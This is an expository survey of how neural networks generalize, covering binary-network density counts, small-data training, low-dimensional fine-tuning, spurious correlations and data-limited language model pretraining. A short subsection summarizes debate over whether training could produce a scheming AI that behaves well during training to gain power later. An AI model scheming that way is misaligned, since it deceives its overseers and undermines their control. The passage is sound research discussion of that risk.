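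Guess and Check would almost never find a network that fits 600 images in ten classes, so Pakman and colleagues estimated a density of states instead. Every weight in their networks is +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite, though enormous. The density g(A, Q) is the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A network chosen at random from those with perfect training accuracy would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the Q with the highest density.

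Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates g with a random walk:

- The algorithm flips a few weights, typically three to nine, and computes the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
- It accepts the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using its current estimates of g.
- It multiplies the estimate for wherever it ends up by a factor f, which makes it less likely to return there.
- Once it has visited all the accuracy levels about equally often, it replaces f with √f and continues, until f is almost 1.

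If the estimate for a new pair of accuracies is 1,000 times as high as for the current pair, the walk moves there only once in 1,000 attempts. It therefore spends as much time at rare accuracy levels as at common ones, and the corrections needed for this give a measure of how common each level is. Pakman and colleagues split the range among several walks that exchanged networks, and the longest run took 645 hours.

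They tested three small convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The base network has 75,958 weights, or about 2,500 per example with 30 images and 127 with 600. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units. For comparison, the researchers trained the same designs by gradient descent on the full training set, with a method adapted to binary weights. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

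| Examples | Network | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 33.4 | 61.2 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 61.5 | 72.8 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 62.0 | 77.5 |
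| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

Guessing on MNIST gives 10 percent accuracy. With 30 training images, a typical fit of the base network beat guessing by 18.5 percentage points, and gradient descent added another 30.2. With 600 images, the typical fit was 65 points above guessing, and gradient descent added only 13.5. The density curves also narrowed as data increased, so perfect fits differed less in quality.

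When training examples are scarce, many of the networks that fit them perfectly generalize poorly, so the training algorithm makes a large difference. More examples rule out most of these poor networks, and it then matters less which of the remaining ones the algorithm selects. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture has more influence as data increase. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues.

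The trend is not uniform. For the deeper network on MNIST, the gap grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The measure also matters, because differences in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent. With 30 MNIST images, the base network's random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent thus has a clear and large advantage with 30 examples, but it is less clear how fast that advantage disappears.

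Binary weights make the counting possible, but they limit what the results imply about ordinary networks. A binary weight cannot start small and grow, and the starting scale was decisive in Peleg and Hein's experiment. The training runs also used Adam, which does not generally find the maximum margin, so the experiment does not identify why trained networks did better. Six hundred examples is still a small dataset. Pakman and colleagues present the work as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training.

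They also doubt that volume is a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the new cases as well as on the network and training set. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of the architecture's preference for simple functions, which does not depend on the new cases.

### Counting arguments about scheming AI

A similar question about what to count came up in AI safety. *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. According to one argument, schemers are the more likely result because many different long-term goals would give an AI a reason to do this, while relatively few goals would make it behave well for the intended reasons.

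In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that the counting argument for scheming would also predict that neural networks overfit, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new cases than generalize. Since networks often generalize anyway, Belrose and Pope argued that such counts are not evidence for scheming either.

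Critics of the overfitting argument, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, answered that one should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions, which gives simple functions much more weight. Such a count does not necessarily predict overfitting, and it might still favor schemers if many parameter settings produce them.

The experiments with seven binary inputs support this distinction. Choosing evenly among functions gives accuracy no better than chance, while counting parameter settings closely predicts what training finds. But counting parameter settings predicts only 28.5 percent accuracy for the base network with 30 MNIST images, where gradient descent reaches 58.7 percent, and it predicts no generalization in very wide matrix factorizations. Applying this method to scheming would also require an estimate of how many of a large model's parameter settings produce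 schemers, and none of these experiments provides one.

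## Small labeled datasets and fine-tuning

Many practical tasks have only tens to thousands of labeled examples, because labeling takes an expert's time. A developer can train a network on them from random starting weights, or fine-tune a network that has already been trained on a much larger dataset. Experiments with training from scratch have given conflicting results on whether small datasets require small networks. Fine-tuning can work even with billions of parameters and very few examples, because the pretrained network needs little change.

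### Large networks trained on few images

Linse and Martinetz (2022), in *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, trained three standard image networks from random weights on collections with up to 200 classes. They used no data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, and every network ended with zero training error. Average test accuracy over five runs, in percent, was:

| Collection (training images per class) | ResNet18, 11 million weights | ResNet101, 43 million | VGG19, 140 million |
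|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models (67) | 49.9 | 58.9 | 68.8 |
| Everyday objects (20) | 42.3 | 44.0 | 54.4 |
| Bird species (30) | 22.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Flowers (20) | 54.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 |
| Car models (about 42) | 20.3 | 24.3 | 16.1 |

Random guessing would be right 1 percent of the time or less. VGG19 had about 21,000 weights per training image on the aircraft dataset. It also learned to tell airplanes from motorbikes with about 95 percent accuracy from 20 images of each, when it had 3.5 million weights per training image.

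Larger networks did not consistently perform worse, but the table cannot separate the effect of size from that of design, because VGG19 is built differently from the two ResNets. VGG19 came last on flowers and cars. The ResNets are more similar to each other, and the larger one did at least as well as the smaller on all five collections. None of the networks did well on the cars, where an older method with hand-designed features had reached 69.5 percent.

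### Experiments that favored smaller networks

*A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2020) concluded that simpler networks can be better when data are scarce. It compared ResNet-20 with three plain convolutional networks on 10 to 1,280 images per class. On CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class and no data augmentation, the widest plain network reached 31.9 percent accuracy and ResNet-20 reached 23.3 percent. With 1,280 images per class, ResNet-20 reached 71.5 percent and the plain network 69.8 percent. With augmentation, ResNet-20 caught up at 160 images per class.

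However, ResNet-20 is more complex only in that it does more computation per image. It has 273,000 parameters, while the widest plain network has 398,000. That widest network also beat the two narrower ones at every sample size on CIFAR-10, although it has 15 times as many parameters as the narrowest. By parameter count, these results favor larger networks. The plain networks also differed from ResNet-20 in using dropout and a different optimizer. Without dropout, the widest one still led with 10 images per class, but ResNet-20 led with 640 images per class.

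Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, provides stronger evidence that larger networks can hurt accuracy when data are scarce. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and no explicit regularization, ResNet-18 reached 64.0 percent test accuracy, while ResNet-152, with five times as many parameters, reached 59.1 percent. With 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, or 50 per class, ResNet-18 reached 28.1 percent and ResNet-152 reached 16.9 percent. With all 50,000 images, ResNet-152 was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and two points behind on CIFAR-100. But the network with the fewest parameters, a fully connected one, did worst at every sample size. Each result is the best test accuracy at any epoch of a single run.

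Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (*When Bigger is Worse*, 2026) trained networks to find solar panels in drone photographs of rooftops in Madagascar. They used five sizes of one design, from 2.6 to 57 million parameters, with four amounts of training data and three image resolutions. They trained each combination three times, for 180 runs in total. The score, between 0 and 1, reflects both how many panels a network finds and how many of its detections are correct.

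As the number of parameters per training image rose from about 300 to 80,000, the score tended to fall. But this ratio also rises when there are fewer images, and having fewer images lowers accuracy at any network size. At the highest resolution, cutting the data to a tenth lowered the smallest network's score from 0.459 to 0.421. Averaged over the same amounts of data, the smallest and largest networks scored 0.409 and 0.413 at the lowest resolution, and 0.444 and 0.390 at the highest. Larger size therefore clearly hurt the score only at the highest resolution. The practical advice to start with the smallest network still holds for this task, since the larger ones need far more computation and gained almost nothing.

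### Why the results conflict

Regularization does not explain the disagreement. Linse and Martinetz trained without it, as did Zhouluo, but they got different results. The solar-panel networks performed worse as they got larger, even with weight decay and augmentation.

Pretraining complicates the comparison, because only the solar-panel networks started from pretrained weights. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi argue that those weights gave no useful head start, since every network scored almost zero on solar panels before fine-tuning. That test is not conclusive, because a network that has never learned to mark solar panels would score near zero even if its edge and shape detectors were useful for finding them.

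Whether a network grows in width or depth may matter too. In Peleg and Hein's experiments with tiny datasets, extra width helped trained networks and extra depth did not. This fits the results for the plain networks, which improved with width, and the CIFAR ResNets, which got worse with depth. But on the fine-grained images, the 101-layer ResNet beat the 18-layer one.

Tuning is a more likely explanation. Both ResNet comparisons used the same settings for every depth, although deeper networks may need a different step size or longer training. Zhouluo's networks trained on 5,000 images received about 4,000 updates, while those trained on the full aircraft collection received more than 60,000. The 152-layer network may have needed more updates. Brigato and Iocchi cite work by Bornschein and colleagues in which larger networks matched or beat smaller ones on small datasets when properly tuned.

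None of the four studies tuned each network size separately, so they cannot show that extra parameters are harmful in themselves. The number of parameters per example is a poor basis for choosing a network. Comparing several designs on held-out images is safer.

### Fine-tuning needs few directions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can learn from a few thousand labels. They restricted fine-tuning to a small number d of adjustable values:

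θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, z is a list of d numbers, all initially zero, and P is a fixed random projection. Changing one entry of z moves all the parameters in a fixed random pattern. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d for which training z achieves 90 percent of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85 percent accuracy, the target is 76.5 percent.

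One task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training pairs. With a version of the method that also learns a scale for each layer, the language model RoBERTa-Large had an intrinsic dimension of 207 on this task, which gives about 18 training pairs per adjustable number. The smaller BERT-Base had an intrinsic dimension of 1,608.

Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks as pretraining progressed. It kept falling, although pretraining did not include those tasks. Larger pretrained models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. The researchers interpret pretraining as learning a way to compress descriptions of tasks, with better models needing shorter descriptions.

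These results show that good solutions lie close to the pretrained weights, along a few directions. They do not prove that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, ends at such a solution. The 90 percent target is also lenient for a yes-or-no task, because guessing alone gives much of the score.

A short description of a model can also guarantee a limit on its test error. Storing 207 numbers at 32 bits each takes 6,624 bits. With 3,700 training examples and 95 percent confidence, the countable-hypothesis bound then adds 79 percentage points to the training error, which is too loose to be useful. A similar task with 363,000 question pairs needed 774 numbers, but the bound adds only 15 points because there are so many more examples. A low intrinsic dimension therefore makes good generalization on the small dataset plausible, but proving it with this bound would take a shorter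 description.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Reinforcement learning can work with a much smaller update. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed each weight matrix W by

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

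U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already in W, and the matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ, which different layers can share.

In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, was trained on 7,500 arithmetic word problems. Adjusting 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, and adjusting 120 raised it to 95. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers. The size of the gain is uncertain, because in another of the study's comparisons the model scored 88.2 percent before this training and 91.8 percent after. In that comparison, which used harder training problems, the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 numbers, and to 55.2 percent when all the parameters were trained.

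Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. A reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. A written solution contains much more, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised training fits the model to all of it. The same method needed about ten times as many parameters for Llama models as for Qwen models, so the number needed depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

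For a 26-byte update trained on 7,500 problems, the bound used above limits the error on new problems to about 10 percentage points more than the training error. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this kind of compression to obtain useful guarantees. The calculation assumes that the pretrained model did not depend on the training problems. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If the data included the same ones, the guarantee no longer holds.

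### Learning from a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, which it attempted 1,024 times at each step. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 74.0 percent. Training on 1,209 problems gave 75.2 percent, and training on 7,500 gave 75.4 percent. The scores after training are from the step with the best test score in each run.

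The model solved the sail problem almost every time within 100 training steps, but its accuracy on other problems kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. By step 1,860, its solution to the sail problem mixed a correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages, but its solutions to new problems were still readable and accurate. Although there was only one label, the model had by then trained on about 1.9 million texts, each its own attempt at a solution.

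Further experiments indicate how little of the gain came from the problem itself:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Full method, with the dataset's answer of 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Full method, with the wrong answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Full method, with the absurd answer 929725 | 64.4% |
| Encouragement of varied output only, no reward | 63.4% |

About 27 of the 39 points gained therefore required no reward. The untrained model often failed to end with an answer in the required format, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fixing this, including when they trained on the larger set. They also find that training on the sail problem produced a clear gain beyond the format fix. Weight decay made almost no difference, so the late improvement differs from the kind of grokking that depends on it.

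The benefit depended heavily on the pretrained model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 40.8 to 45.8 percent when trained on the sail problem, and to 43.2 percent when trained on 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially constructed problem worked better. The single problem probably makes the model use abilities it already has more often, so these results do not show that a network can learn mathematics from one example.

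### What held-out data cannot settle

A network that does well on held-out examples may still fail when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently under new conditions. Underspecification means that the training data and the usual test do not determine how a model will behave under those conditions.

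Suppose a linear model predicts a quantity from two sensor readings that have always been equal. The weights (5, 5) and (10, 0) then give the same predictions on the training data and on held-out examples from the same source, so both models can have a perfect test score. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the first reads 1, the models predict 5 and 10, respectively. Only examples in which the readings differ, or knowledge of how the sensors work, could show which prediction is right; even a million more examples with equal readings would not.

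### Larger networks and rare groups

In a spurious correlation, a feature is associated with the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women. A network that recognizes blond hair partly from signs of gender can do well on average and still misclassify blond men.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, divided photographs of people into four groups by hair color and gender, then trained networks of different widths with a loss that gave each group the same total weight. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6 percent of test images in its worst group. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error misclassified more than 60 percent in their worst group, although their average error was lower.

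The pattern was similar for Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water bird images, mostly with matching backgrounds. A model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, while models that fitted every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4 percent.

A simulation with 3,000 training examples shows why a large model may rely on a spurious attribute. The attribute matches the label in 90 percent of the examples and is easy to detect, so a rule based on it is wrong on only 10 percent. The genuine features are noisy, so a rule based on them is wrong on about 16 percent. To fit every example, the model has to memorize about 480 if it uses the genuine features, but only 300 if it uses the spurious attribute.

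Memorizing an example takes extra weight, so a preference for small weights favors the spurious rule. In a simplified linear model, Sagawa and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants, the squared norm of the weights is

at most 1 + n_min/s² with the spurious feature

at least n/s² with the genuine feature

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number in the rare groups, and s² is the squared length of the noise the model uses to tell examples apart. When the rare groups are small enough, the spurious rule needs less weight. The model then memorizes the rare training examples and misclassifies new examples from those groups.

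A small model cannot memorize the exceptions to a spurious rule. When the groups are weighted equally, that rule is wrong on half of the total weight, so the small model does better with the genuine features. The group weights lose their effect once a linear model can fit every example, because gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin solution, which depends on the examples but not on their weights. In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, compared with about 55 percent for the largest models. When the groups were the same size, the largest models did best.

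One option is to discard examples from the common groups until all groups are the same size. On CelebA, this left 3.4 percent of the training data, but a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1 percent. Its average error was 11.1 percent, about the same as that of the best small network trained on all the data. When the groups were balanced, making networks larger reduced both worst-group and average error.

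*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) narrowed the earlier claim that larger networks are harmful. In its experiments, networks trained without group weights generally did no worse on their worst group as they grew, and larger pretrained ones did better on Waterbirds and a language task. This is compatible with the earlier work, because Sagawa and colleagues had also found that ordinary training does badly on rare groups at every size. Larger networks do harm mainly by undoing the benefit of the group weights.

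*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that balancing the classes, which does not require group labels, can greatly change how worst-group accuracy varies with model size. The theory in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that error on rare groups can peak at different model sizes, depending on the number of features per example. Comparing only two sizes could therefore make increasing model size look either harmful or helpful.

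The memorization mechanism has more direct support. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorization of rare-group examples to a small share of a network's neurons. Altering those neurons sharply reduced accuracy on the rare groups but hardly changed accuracy on the common ones.

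## Language models, from plentiful text to scarce text

Fine-tuning a language model depends on pretraining with a huge amount of text. In the early 2020s, developers used more and more text per parameter, which moved language models deep into the data-rich regime. But computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, so researchers have begun to study pretraining with scarce text. In many of their experiments, models again have more parameters than training tokens, and they overfit unless they are regularized.

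### From two tokens per parameter to two thousand

Before large web datasets were available, researchers often tested language models on small collections such as Penn Treebank, which has about a million words. They limited overfitting by using dropout and weight decay and by averaging several models.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how loss falls as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. They recommended using most of any extra computing for a larger model. With ten times the computing, the model should be 5.5 times as large but the training text only 1.8 times as long. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, both would instead be about 3.2 times as large, with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

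The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. Developers therefore began training small models on far more text than the rule recommends. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Such a model has no generalization gap if it is trained in a single pass over fresh text.

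This practice depends on a growing supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold per year, while web text grows by 3 percent. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute requires twice the text. At these rates, the text needed would grow 32-fold over five years, while the supply would grow by 16 percent.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

A language model may predict a training sentence well because it memorized the sentence or because it learned general patterns of the language. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. A model's predictions can be used to compress text, with likelier text taking fewer bits. If a sentence takes 60 bits to encode with the reference model and 15 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 45 bits about that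 sentence.

A model can learn random text only by memorizing it, so the amount it learns directly measures its capacity. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

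The figure is a lower bound because training may not find the best way to store the data. It also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of much smaller transformers, while an earlier study of stored facts estimated about 2.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it cannot have memorized more than a small part. Kim and colleagues trained their models on only 200 million tokens, which would take about a billion bits to encode with a good model. By the same estimate, their model with 150 million parameters could hold about half of that text, and the one with 1.4 billion would have about five times the capacity needed to hold all of it.

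Morris and colleagues found a version of double descent on real text as they enlarged the dataset. Test loss rose as the dataset's size in bits approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left for individual examples has to store what the examples have in common. The peak in least squares also appears where data and capacity match, but Morris and colleagues measure both in bits.

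Memorization of individual passages became harder to detect as datasets grew. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and tested whether a model could complete a training passage from its first words. With enough training data, the model completed training passages no more often than passages it had never seen. They also fitted a formula for the success of membership inference attacks, which use the model's loss on a passage to infer whether it was in the training data. The formula predicts that these attacks do no better than chance at 100 or more tokens per parameter. In six tests on larger models, four predictions were within three points of the measured score, and the worst was off by nine. The formula describes average passages, so attacks may still succeed on unusual or frequently repeated ones.

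### What a repeated token is worth

The obvious response to a shortage of text is to use it more than once. Early results seemed to conflict. In 2022 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with 800 million parameters on a mix of 90 percent fresh text and 10 percent repeated text, which was a small sample repeated 100 times. The model performed no better than one half its size. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues repeated whole datasets and found that training for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as training on the same amount of fresh text.

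Muennighoff and colleagues proposed that U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first epoch, are worth

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens. They estimated R* at about 15.4. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.6. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4.

According to this formula, repeating data can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. Kim and colleagues found that loss eventually rises, and note that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most runs in which this happened. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with single passes over the same unique text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss.

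Chai and Xiong measure the value of repetition directly. For each run they find how much fresh text, read once, would give the same loss. If four epochs over 1 billion tokens match a single pass over 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens have done the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.8. In their main experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

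2.7 (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D is the total number of training tokens, repeats included, and N the number of parameters. That is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

They also compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on

z = (R − 1)N/U

where R now counts all epochs and N includes every parameter. In bits per byte of new text, the extra loss was about 0.02 z^1.07. For a model with 100 million parameters and four epochs over 1 billion tokens, z is 0.3 and the cost is about 0.006. A model ten times as large pays nearly 12 times as much for repeating the same text.

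This largely reconciles the earlier results. Four epochs at Chinchilla's ratio give a z of about 0.6 and an extra loss of only 0.01, while repeating a small sample 100 times gives that sample a very large z. The formula also explains why studies disagreed about model size. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a model with 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one with 2 billion. The best number stayed near four on web text when they gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter.

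The order of repetition and the type of text matter as well as the number of tokens. Repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole dataset, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly closed the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text, because the model did worse on both. Code tolerated less repetition than prose.

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their constants may not apply to other training recipes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) covers models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters at two strengths of weight decay. Chai and Xiong cite its finding that stronger weight decay makes repeating data less harmful.

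### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited computing

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computing. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured loss as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 3.75 is equivalent to choosing among e^3.75, or about 43, equally likely tokens.

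Their standard recipe used a weight decay of 0.1, a common default. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. Training for too many epochs raised the loss. Adding parameters eventually raised it too, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay as well. Starting from a promising combination of settings, they doubled or halved the number of epochs and the weight decay, and moved the learning rate up or down a step, until no single change helped. The best settings were:

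| Parameters | Parameters per token | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 3 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 8 | 3.2 |

The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. At each step, the optimizer used here shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the largest model's peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 halves a weight in about 220 steps unless gradient updates offset the decay. One epoch takes about 800 steps, so a weight that helps with only one passage shrinks substantially before that passage appears again. With a weight decay of 0.1, halving would take about 6,900 steps, which is longer than the whole run.

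Under the tuned recipe, larger models were always better. The losses followed

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The first term is the part that a larger model can remove. It is about 0.17 at 300 million parameters and 0.04 at 1.4 billion, and doubling N roughly halves it. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

The researchers had to repeat the tuning at every size. When they gave all the models the weight decay that suited the smallest, loss no longer fell steadily with size. One flaw in the comparison is that their largest model has only 16 layers, while the model with 600 million parameters has 24. The largest model's unusual shape may have contributed to its poor result under the standard recipe, although strong weight decay was enough to put it ahead.

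### Averaging several models

Another way to use computing power is to train several models on the same text, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and combine their predictions. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the models' predicted probabilities, converted the averages back to probabilities, and rescaled them to sum to 1.

As the number of 300-million-parameter models in an ensemble, K, increased, the loss approached a limit of 3.34, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. An ensemble of three already had a lower loss than that predicted for a single infinitely large model. However, the members cannot be too small, since even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would not match the single-model limit.

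The best settings for a single model differ from those for a member of a large ensemble. Giving each member twice as many epochs and half the weight decay lowered the limit to 3.27. Each model then overfits more, but they overfit in different ways, and averaging removes much of the difference. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that each model learns only some of the useful features in the data, so that an ensemble covers more of them.

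Finally, they combined both approaches by letting the number of models and the size of each grow without limit:

| Recipe, 200 million tokens | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size | 3.75 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Eight models with 300 million parameters | 3.32 | Measured |
| Unlimited models with 300 million parameters, tuned for ensembling | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
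| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated twice |

By their estimate, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performs as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The best single model performs as well as the recipe would with 2.09 times as much.

A small model can retain much of the benefit. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. Even a single model could teach another of the same size. The teacher's loss was 3.71 and the student's was 3.44. This worked only when the student also trained on the original text. With generated text alone, the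 student's loss was 4.07.

The best ensemble also beat the best model from the standard recipe by about nine percentage points on three sets of science and common-sense questions. In a separate experiment, an ensemble of eight copies of an existing model with 3 billion parameters, each trained further on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 percent on mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with ordinary settings scored 39.2 percent.

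### How far to trust an extrapolated limit

Some of these limits are much closer to the measurements than others. The fitted law puts the model with 1.4 billion parameters about 0.04 above its limit of 3.43, and repeating the fit with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02. The 3.17 figure is less certain because the researchers estimated the loss of an infinite ensemble from at most five models at each of four model sizes, then fitted a second curve to those four estimates. They advise treating the limits as rough.

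The choice of formula matters too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, fitted several laws to Kim and colleagues' results for single models with tuned weight decay. One was the usual Chinchilla formula,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

This formula implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In Xu and colleagues' own experiments, extra text helped large models more, probably because small models lacked the capacity to use it. They therefore proposed a law in which model size and data interact, and it fitted both sets of results much better.

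For an infinitely large model and 200 million tokens, the losses predicted by the Chinchilla formula and the new law differ by only about 0.05. With unlimited text as well, the Chinchilla formula gives a lowest possible loss of 2.66 and the new law gives 2.44. Kim and colleagues' own fits give between 1.89 and 1.96. The disagreement is even larger on Xu and colleagues' data, with limits of 2.11 and 0.31. These limits are supposed to estimate how unpredictable text is, which small datasets cannot determine.

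Kim and colleagues predict that their recipes will still save data at larger scales, because the recipes improve at similar rates as text is added. But their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/9,000 of the 15 trillion used to train the model with 8 billion parameters.

### Hiding words as a second regularizer

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden words, while ordinary language models learn to predict the next word. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that a diffusion model trains on a different corrupted version of a passage each time the passage repeats. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when text is scarce.

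Xu and colleagues traced most of this advantage to weak regularization of the ordinary models. With 100 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. The diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so the difference does not prove that the ordinary model is better.

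They then trained the model on both the original passage and a copy with up to half its tokens hidden at random, with the loss on the copy counting 0.4 times as much as the loss on the original. When a detail peculiar to one passage is hidden, the model cannot use it to recognize the passage, which encourages the model to learn patterns that also occur elsewhere.

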